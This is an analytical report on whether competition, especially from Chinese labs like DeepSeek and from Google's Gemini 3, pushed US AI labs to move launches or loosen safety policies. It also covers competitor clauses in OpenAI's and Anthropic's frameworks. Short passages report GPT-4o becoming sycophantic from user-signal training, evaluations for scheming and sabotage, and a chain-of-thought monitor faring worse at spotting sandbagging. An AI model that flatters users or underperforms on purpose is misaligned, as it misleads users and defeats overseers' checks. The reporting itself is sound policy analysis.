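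R1 seems to have affected Meta's research more than its budget. In late January the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed insiders, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply and what Llama could borrow from them. Llama 4, released on 5 April, is consistent with that report. Like DeepSeek's models, it used a design called mixture of experts, which saves money by running only part of the model for each word. But Meta could have learned the design elsewhere, since earlier models from the French company Mistral also used it.

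Meta's launch of Llama 4 went badly. Meta advertised a high ranking for it on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but it had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that people couldn't download. Meta was also still training Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

It's hard to blame much of this on DeepSeek. Just before Llama 4 launched, The Information reported that Meta had delayed it at least twice because it fell short in reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's R1 was strong in both, so it may have raised the standard Meta felt it had to meet. If so, competition from DeepSeek delayed Llama 4 rather than speeding up its release.

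Goldman had written on 1 April that Meta would release Llama 4 at the end of the month, but Meta released it on the first Saturday of April, five days after OpenAI announced its own open-weight plan. No public message or testimony links the date to either OpenAI or DeepSeek. Meta also chose which version to enter on the leaderboard, but a company under pressure from any competitor might want to look better than it is.

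### One more competitor

Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, now could too. Anthropic is one of those American companies, so by his count DeepSeek's arrival gave it three to five serious competitors instead of two to four.

Amodei called DeepSeek's arrival a milestone and a matter of concern, but he thought people were "way overreacting". For more than a year, Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable lab. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, which gave him a reason to play up the threat from DeepSeek. His description of the company as one addition to an existing list of competitors is more believable for that reason.

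He said the United States would need "some amount of acceleration" to stay ahead of China, and that the more it accelerated, the less time it would have to be careful. But he was talking about national progress over several years, and he gave no example of Anthropic moving a launch or cutting a test.

### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Stronger Chinese models followed in 2026. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. An Associated Press report in Sowetan says that soon after Kimi K3 came out, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world, with only Claude Fable 5 (from Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (from OpenAI) ahead of it.

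There is no documented case of an American lab changing its prices, release dates or safety tests because of any of these three models. The Associated Press report, which covers all three, doesn't mention one. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt price changes than launch date changes, because labs could have given large customers private discounts, while people would notice if an announced date moved.

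By September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI under a new name). These models came out within about two months, but the labs must have begun most of the work on them before July, so the timing is weak evidence that they were responding to Kimi K3.

Two other facts suggest that Kimi K3 didn't make US frontier labs move faster. Claude Fable 5 still ranked first on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, and OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, within weeks of Moonshot's launch.

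The best-documented American response came from the government, which accused Chinese developers of copying American models. In September the FBI and two other agencies alleged "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. China rejected the accusation and said that many AI companies use the technique.

### Why cheap open models affect prices first

Any cloud company can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. Competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running the chips. An American lab with a closed model of similar quality then has to charge less or offer something extra. But a Chinese model that is a few months behind competes with the American lab's current models, not the one it is about to launch. Altman told Stratechery that he expected all models except those at the "very, very leading edge" to become commodities quite quickly.

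Amodei thinks the open weights themselves matter little. He told ChinaTalk that every model has to run on somebody's servers, and that in Anthropic's experience a model's strength accounts for 80 to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor. He sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. It's probably true of customers who would rent a model through the cloud anyway, but not of a bank that wants to keep its data on its own premises.

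Launch dates depend on what a lab loses by waiting. Suppose a lab can charge more for a new model until a competitor matches it. If the competitor's own model is nearly ready, the lab loses a month of higher prices by delaying its launch a month. But if the competitor first needs to study or distil the lab's model, the delay holds the competitor back too, so the lab can charge the higher prices for just as long, starting a month later.

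Chinese labs are somewhere between these two cases. They learn a lot from American models, but Amodei credited DeepSeek with important innovations of its own. So an American lab probably loses less by making a Chinese competitor wait than by letting a domestic one launch first.

Over the longer run, cheap Chinese models could still lead American labs to release new models more often, without being the reason for any particular launch date. If a follower catches up in four and a half months instead of seven, each new model can sell at a high price for about a third less time. A lab that needs the same income then has to release models more often or charge more while it leads.

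## OpenAI's "code red" over Gemini 3 and the clustering of US releases

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later, reportedly earlier than planned because of its competitors. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, had not changed o3-mini's release date.

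### The memo

Nobody has published the whole memo, but several reporters described it. Goldman, citing The Information, wrote that Altman wanted more resources for ChatGPT because of growing pressure from Google and other rivals. The week before, he had warned staff to expect "rough vibes" from Google's resurgence. Goldman also mentioned Anthropic and Meta, but in her own description of the field. The passages reporters quoted from the memo don't mention any Chinese company.

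OpenAI had commercial reasons to worry. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputes those estimates.

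According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. To free up staff, OpenAI put off advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) adds that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Neither report mentions safety work among the projects OpenAI postponed.

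*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), which reprints the Journal article in full on Low's blog, describes an old argument inside OpenAI between product managers, who wanted a better ChatGPT, and researchers, who cared more about reaching AGI. Altman sided with the product managers, although OpenAI says the two aims don't conflict. Spending eight weeks on a chatbot's speed and personality makes much more sense as a defence against Google than as a way to reach AGI before China.

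Altman's top priority was "better use of user signals", such as people's clicks on the answers they prefer. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on these signals. This training made people use ChatGPT more, but it also helped make the model sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree with people. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe, and families of users who died by suicide or became delusional have since sued. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to avoid giving the signals too much weight. If that adjustment isn't enough, competition with Google could make ChatGPT less safe even if testers get as much time as before.

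### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

Citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, Warren reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 ‘code red’ response to Google is coming next week* that pressure from competitors had led the company to move the launch of GPT-5.2 from later in December to 9 December. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) repeated the claim and 9to5Mac reported the same date, but both relied on Warren, so neither independently confirms his report. OpenAI launched the model two days after the date he gave.

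OpenAI's executives denied to reporters that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3, saying they had been working on it for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it existed before the memo. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* that one outside tester said he had had access since 25 November.

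The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Warren's sources claimed only that OpenAI had changed GPT-5.2's launch date in response to Gemini 3, not that it had built the model in response. Since the original date was also in December, OpenAI can't have brought the launch forward by more than about three weeks.

Simo's remark about the week also leaves open whether Gemini 3 affected the timing. Altman had already told staff in the memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, so the code red can't have determined the week. Gemini 3, which had come out 13 days before the memo, could have. Simo and other executives also denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3, but they had an obvious interest in not looking rattled. Warren's sources were anonymous, but they knew the schedule well enough to be only two days off. OpenAI probably moved the launch forward by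 somewhere between a few days and three weeks.

Executives overruled some employees who asked for a later release date, according to the Journal article that Low reprinted. The employees wanted time to improve the model, which might mean making it safer but could equally mean making it faster or more pleasant to talk to. The article doesn't give the number of employees who asked, and Mowshowitz noted that it could have been three out of 25.

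### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published GPT-5.2's system card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on launch day, which it had failed to do for GPT-4o. In the card, OpenAI doesn't state how long testers had, and it describes the safeguards as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Two outside firms also tested the model. Irregular measured its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of it).

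OpenAI says it based its conclusions about cyber abilities and AI self-improvement on final versions of the model. For those tests, this addresses the complaint insiders made in April about testing unfinished checkpoints.

GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. On one cyber benchmark, testers ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. Neither problem is alarming, and both could have happened without a rush, but more time might have helped with either.

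In April 2026, more than four months after the launch, OpenAI added a section on whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking overall, and substantially worse on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Customers had been using the model without this information. But OpenAI took the methods from papers dated 2025 and 2026, so some of the tests may not have been finished at the launch.

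We therefore know of no safety test that OpenAI dropped to launch earlier. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness either, but he doubted that OpenAI could give each model proper attention if it released one every month. GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. A week later, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), which described a coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, as having significantly stronger cyber abilities.

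### The code red over DeepSeek

Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had declared a code red over DeepSeek earlier in 2025, before the one over Google (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). Kahn and colleagues also list Anthropic's Claude as a cause. Altman's remark is good evidence that a Chinese lab can set off the same kind of internal alarm as an American one, and it counts against the view that only domestic rivals matter.

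We know much less about what the DeepSeek code red involved. These accounts don't show which projects OpenAI stopped or whether it moved a launch. The clearest changes after R1 were to what OpenAI let people see and download. OpenAI told Fortune that its eight-week code red over Gemini 3 was longer than previous ones, though it attributed this to the holidays.

Altman compared a code red to acting early in a pandemic, and he expected to declare one or two a year for a long time. According to Windows Central, he also said that Gemini 3 had less impact than OpenAI first feared, although, like DeepSeek, it had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products. If each code red lasted eight weeks, two a year would put OpenAI under one for almost a third of the time, which would make it more like an ordinary management tool than a sign of panic.

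### Whether American launches cluster

GPT-5.2 is one case. If American labs often time their launches in response to each other, different labs should launch close together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a lab's rivals launch models at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. A window that runs from *w* days before the lab's own launch to *w* days after it is 2*w* days long, so on average it contains 2*wr*/365 rival launches. The chance that it contains none is e^(−2*wr*/365), which means that the chance of at least one is:

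1 − e^(−2*wr*/365)

With 12 rival launches a year, about 37% of launches would come within seven days of a rival's even if the labs ignored each other completely.

Chinese labs release about 16 models a month, or 192 a year. At that rate, the chance that an American launch falls within a week of some Chinese release by coincidence is above 99%, so such closeness isn't evidence that American labs are responding to Chinese ones. But most of those models are no threat to a frontier lab. The more serious competitors, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out between April and July 2026, a rate of about nine a year. At that rate the chance is 29%, low enough that a consistent pattern would be some evidence of a response.

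The table lists the main general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched in 2025. It leaves out smaller, coding, developer-only and open-weight models, and one model that remained experimental.

| Model | Lab | Launch in 2025 | Nearest rival launch in the table | Days apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February | GPT-4.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 |
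| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | o3 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May | o3 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August | GPT-5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September | GPT-5.1 | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 12 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November | GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
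| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 |

(Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March, which doesn't affect the count.)

OpenAI and Anthropic each faced seven rival launches that year, so each of their own launches had a 24% chance of falling within a week of a rival's. Google faced ten, which raises the chance to 32%. By chance, about three of the 12 launches (25%) should have been that close to a rival's, but seven (58%) were.

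The launches look clustered, but 12 are too few to be sure. Seven of them form four close pairs, with Gemini 3 Pro counted in two. Chance alone would produce slightly fewer than two pairs on average, and four or more in roughly one year out of ten.

The result also depends on the choice of models and window. Adding o3-mini (31 January) and Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February) raises the count to nine out of 14, against about four expected by chance. Shortening the window to five days reduces the original count to four out of 12, against about two expected. Launches are closer together than expected in every version, but the difference is not large enough to be conclusive in any of them.

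GPT-5.2 isn't among the seven, although it has the best evidence in the table that its release date changed because of a competitor. It came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so it falls outside the one-week window. A 30-day window would include it, but then about two-thirds of OpenAI's launches would count as close by chance.

### The close pairs of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). If labs launch only on weekdays and a lab's rivals together launch 12 models a year, a given launch has about a one in 22 chance of falling on the same day as a rival's.

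OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* goes further, claiming that OpenAI timed its announcement for the exact moment of Anthropic's. Such exact timing is hard to explain by chance. But the brief gives no source for the claim about intent, and it gives the day as Wednesday, though 5 February was a Thursday. OpenAI plausibly learned Anthropic's launch time and matched it. If so, it still needed a finished model, and matching the hour need not have shortened testing.

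The other pair is Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This gap is less unusual, since the formula gives a 12% chance of a rival launch within two days. OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra in August, so its safeguards probably affected the launch date. Without a memo or an insider's account, the two-day gap doesn't show that either company was responding to the other.

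Adding both pairs to the 2025 count would raise the observed share, but it would also bias it. People remember these launches because they came so close together, and a fair count would also have to include every 2026 launch that had no rival launch around the same time.

### Why dates can't settle the cause

Even a much longer list would leave other explanations for clustering. Labs get new chips at about the same time, and they have similar seasonal reasons to launch. Four of the 12 launches in 2025, and two of the year's four close pairs, fell between 12 November and 11 December, when any company might want to release a product before the holidays. The February pair came just before the Super Bowl, a big week for advertising.

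A lab can also finish a model and hold it until a rival releases one. Anthropic couldn't have built Opus 4.5 in the six days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, but it could have had the model ready and timed the release as a response to Google. Holding the model wouldn't have sped up research or testing, and might even have given testers more time.

Some responses to competitors also make launches less clustered. If a lab delays a launch by two weeks to avoid sharing the news with a competitor, that competitor has influenced the date, but the launch looks independent. A lab may also hear of a rival's plans and launch first, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. The rival's launch then comes second even though it prompted the timing of the first.

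Warren wrote that OpenAI's planned release dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. Outsiders can't tell which of these caused a shift without the date the lab had planned before its rival acted and a record of why that date changed. Warren's sources gave a rough account of both for GPT-5.2.

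## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A lab writes its safety policy before it knows which rival will launch next, so the policy can't be an excuse invented after a rushed release. A lab that includes a clause about competitors also has to state in advance what a rival would have to do before the lab weakened a safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such clauses, and neither company's clauses distinguish between American and foreign rivals.

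### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI revised its safety policy on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

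The competitor clause applies if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, the company set itself four conditions. It would:

- rigorously confirm that the risk had actually changed
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment
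- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are hard to meet if the other developer runs its model on its own servers with somewhat weaker filters. They are much easier to meet if it has released an open-weight model. People can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, so almost any protection OpenAI kept would be stronger. OpenAI could also argue that loosening its own safeguards added little risk because attackers already had the other model. The main remaining obstacles would be confirmation and public acknowledgement.

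Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a Chinese lab could trigger the clause more easily than most American labs, even though the clause applies equally to both. The Chinese lab would still have to build a model dangerous enough to count as High. An American lab with weak safeguards could also trigger the clause.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to this step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but a reader might struggle to tell how much a competitor's weak safeguards affected the decision.

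Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause when it appeared, and The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports of shorter safety reviews at OpenAI. The two complaints are separate, because the clause lets OpenAI lower the level of protection on a released model but does not let it shorten testing.

### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it makes under the clause, and we know of no such announcement. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI hasn't formally invoked the clause, but not that competitors' safeguards have never affected its decisions.

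In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless OpenAI adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework also covers smaller disasters than the older policy, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

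OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the competitor clause stayed in place. If OpenAI invoked the clause, it would still have to meet the standards in its legal document. This offers some protection against a race, although OpenAI itself judges what level of risk is acceptable.

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was strengthening its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Although OpenAI was tightening its rules, a company would be tempted to drop a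 safeguard with that much overhead if a close rival did without it.

In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework it was applying. OpenAI had said in that framework that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical, but it evidently had not done so. It is unclear whether the updated policy will keep the competitor clause.

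### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from an AI company. The company promised to pause training and deployment if a model gained abilities before the safeguards specified for them were in place. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

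The promise always had an exception, and Anthropic widened it over time:

| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Act so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and presses the US government to regulate |
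| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Fall well behind, or show that its own safeguards are strong | Must delay until its own safeguards are good enough |

Anthropic wrote the 2023 exception for "a clearly bad actor", so an ordinary competitor couldn't have triggered it. After October 2024, a company like Google or OpenAI could have triggered the exception by moving ahead with weaker protection.

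When Anthropic made this change in 2024, the clause made more sense as a response to American rivals than to Chinese ones. DeepSeek hadn't yet released R1, and Chinese labs were still well behind, so the labs that might soon have passed one of Anthropic's thresholds were American. Anthropic's planned remedy also suits a domestic rival best, since the US government can regulate an American lab directly but can only restrict a Chinese one from outside. Anthropic may, however, have been planning for later years.

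Before version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did less. As Williams and Freund explain, it now starts with lower requirements and adopts stricter ones only if other companies do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic didn't weaken its existing safeguards, and it promised to keep its filters and access controls against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. But it no longer promises on its own to protect its models' parameters from theft by hostile states, which is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

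### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic sets out its remaining competitor commitments in an appendix. The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has applied since 8 July and describes three scenarios:

1. **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
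2. **Competitors with strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
3. **General improvement.** A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay anything.

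A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the standard met if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. In July it specified that a steady overall pace wouldn't meet this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The first two commitments therefore don't cover ordinary launches like those released every few weeks.

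Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and is far ahead of every American lab, but a Chinese lab is close behind. The first scenario doesn't apply, because Anthropic lacks clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that the Chinese lab's safeguards are good. If the safeguards are weak, or Anthropic can't tell whether they are good, it has no duty to delay.

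The answer is the same if every Chinese lab is far behind and OpenAI is close. Anthropic writes only of a "competitor", so one close rival with weak or unproven safeguards is enough to remove the duty, wherever it is based. Even if Chinese competition disappeared, OpenAI's presence would still prevent the first scenario from applying.

Anthropic doesn't define "soon", the word that determines how close a rival must be to remove the duty. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were about seven weeks apart, and Moonshot was about four and a half months behind. A three-month cutoff would include only the American rival, OpenAI, while a six-month cutoff would also include Moonshot.

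The lead also limits how long any delay would last. If Anthropic were five months ahead and considered a three-month lead significant, a competitor that kept advancing would end Anthropic's duty to delay after about two months.

Nationality could still matter, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about its competitors' safety. American labs operating in California must publish their safety frameworks, and their staff often move between companies. If a Chinese lab near the frontier published less, Anthropic would find it harder to show that every close competitor was careful. One secretive lab could keep the second scenario from applying, even if all the American labs had excellent safeguards.

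When a careless rival is close, Anthropic has to rely on its own judgement about whether to pause. In April 2026, it revised an appendix from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adding that the appendix doesn't stop it from pausing in other circumstances and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic describes the changes in this revision, version 3.1, as mostly clarifications. Staff can cite the added text when arguing for a pause, but it doesn't oblige the company to pause.

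### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In a post accompanying version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The company cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

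Only the last two reasons concern other organisations, and Anthropic doesn't blame a particular competitor for the change in the post. In the policy itself, Anthropic starts with competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept that sentence in July 2026, almost three years after first promising to pause.

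Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and explained it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He thought the old policy discouraged staff from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to stop. He also wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one lab as an opportunity, but he declined to name them. He expected the competitor commitments to do little good or harm, partly because a lab seldom knows enough about its rivals' safeguards.

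Karnofsky named no competitors, whereas Anthropic's paper *2028*, published three months later, warned of Chinese labs and described American ones as peers. Anthropic may have left out names to avoid offending American companies it hoped would cooperate. A general rule is also easier to maintain than a list of rivals that changes every few months. The contrast doesn't show which competitors worried Anthropic most, but the company could easily have limited its exception to China and chose not to.

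### Whether one exception permits the next

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

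Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding. The objection is a strong one, because such a promise matters most when the company has a lot to lose by pausing. If Anthropic can rewrite the promise before that point, its competitors have little reason to rely on it and hold back themselves.

There is already weak evidence that one lab's policy has influenced another's. OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic widened its own exception, and acknowledged that some of its new reports paralleled Anthropic's updated policy. But OpenAI didn't say it had borrowed the competitor clause, and two companies facing the same problem could easily have written similar clauses independently.

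Exceptions might build on each other. If two labs have strong safeguards, a third has almost none, and both careful labs follow OpenAI's rule, the first may lower its protection to slightly above the third lab's level, provided this adds little risk. The second lab then makes the same calculation, but the first lab's decision has already raised the overall risk. Each change may look small even if their combined effect is not.

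Requiring the two careful labs to stay more protective than the third prevents an endless decline in safeguards. But the least careful lab could still set the standard for the others, even if it isn't their closest competitor, and whether it is American or Chinese.

These clauses are easiest to defend when a careless rival is close. A lab that stopped alone would then lose customers and influence, and the dangerous model would probably arrive only slightly later. But Anthropic says that situation hasn't arisen, so it gave up its promise in advance. It could have kept the 2024 version and used the exception when it needed to.

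Williams and Freund answer that this would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the risk, even when they added a lot. The new policy leaves that temptation in place. Anthropic may still go ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, but in a published risk report it must now compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

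Such a report could show which competitors Anthropic had in mind when it decided to proceed, which the policy does not specify. However, the company may remove sensitive passages, which could include the names of rivals.

Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A US law could require every American lab to make a strong case that its most capable models are safe. If no Chinese lab were close, that could be enough to trigger Anthropic's second scenario, and Anthropic would have to match its American competitors' safeguards before going further. If a Chinese lab were close behind and there were no strong evidence about its safeguards, Anthropic would still have to follow the law, but Anthropic's own policy would not require it to delay.

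## Rivalry among Chinese labs: the 2024 price war and after

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies treat a Chinese lab like any other competitor. In their home market, Chinese labs' close competitors are nearly all Chinese. When DeepSeek set a very low price in May 2024, six other Chinese companies cut their prices within about 16 days. These labs also compare their models with American ones, so foreign rivals matter to them, but mostly as a standard to reach.

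### Sixteen days in May

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model, and charged developers about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens. That was about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng.

| Company | Date in May 2024 | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
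| DeepSeek | 6 | V2 | 1 yuan |
| Zhipu | About 11 | An entry-level model | Reduced |
| ByteDance | 15 | Doubao Pro | 0.8 yuan |
| Alibaba | 21 | Qwen-Long | 0.5 yuan, down from 20 |
| Baidu | 21 | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free |
| iFlytek | 22 | Spark Lite | Free |
| Tencent | About 22 | Hunyuan-Lite | Free |

Liang thought ByteDance was the first real follower, because it cut the price of its flagship model to match his. Zhipu had cut prices a few days earlier, but its models comparable to V2 stayed expensive. Alibaba then undercut ByteDance, and Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said it was probably responding to ByteDance's launch, according to Disruption Banking. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reports that Baidu made its models free four hours after Alibaba's announcement. Baidu had probably prepared the change after one of the earlier cuts, since four hours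 is very little time to plan it. Tencent and iFlytek soon followed, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*.

The best models did not become as cheap as the headline cuts suggest. Alibaba's 97% discount applied to Qwen-Long. Qwen-max, Alibaba's equivalent of GPT-4 Turbo, still cost 40 yuan per million input tokens after a 67% discount, 80 times the price of Qwen-Long. Baidu's free models were lighter versions of Ernie, as Fortune (2024) noted.

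Chinese companies compared their prices with American ones, but no American lab took part in the price war. Because ChatGPT was unavailable in China, customers who found one Chinese lab too expensive would usually go to another. Price cuts also don't reduce the time testers have.

### How DeepSeek could charge so little

When a model writes an answer, it keeps a record of the text so far in the chip's memory so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new word. These records take up a lot of space, which limits how many customers one chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's engineers developed a way to compress them called multi-head latent attention, which cut their memory use to 5–13% of the usual design's. If memory for these records were the only limit, a chip could serve roughly eight to 20 times as many customers. DeepSeek also saved computing power with its own version of mixture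 of experts.

Liang said DeepSeek priced V2 slightly above cost and neither subsidised customers nor made exorbitant profits. He was surprised that other companies cared so much. He believed the big companies had much higher costs and were matching its prices at a loss, as Chinese internet companies had often done to win users. He said DeepSeek's goal was AGI and it offered cloud services along the way, so poaching users was not its main aim.

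DeepSeek's founder had good reason to sound indifferent, since his competitors had just lost money copying him, but the company probably wasn't mainly trying to win a price war. It had no consumer app at the time, and it had published the design that made V2 cheap, which other companies could use to lower their own costs.

### Thin margins

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could pay for cheap models with money from their other businesses, which most start-ups couldn't do. Le reported at the time that the price cuts were putting pressure on start-ups (*Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*). That July, Liang expected two or three of China's six other large-model start-ups to survive.

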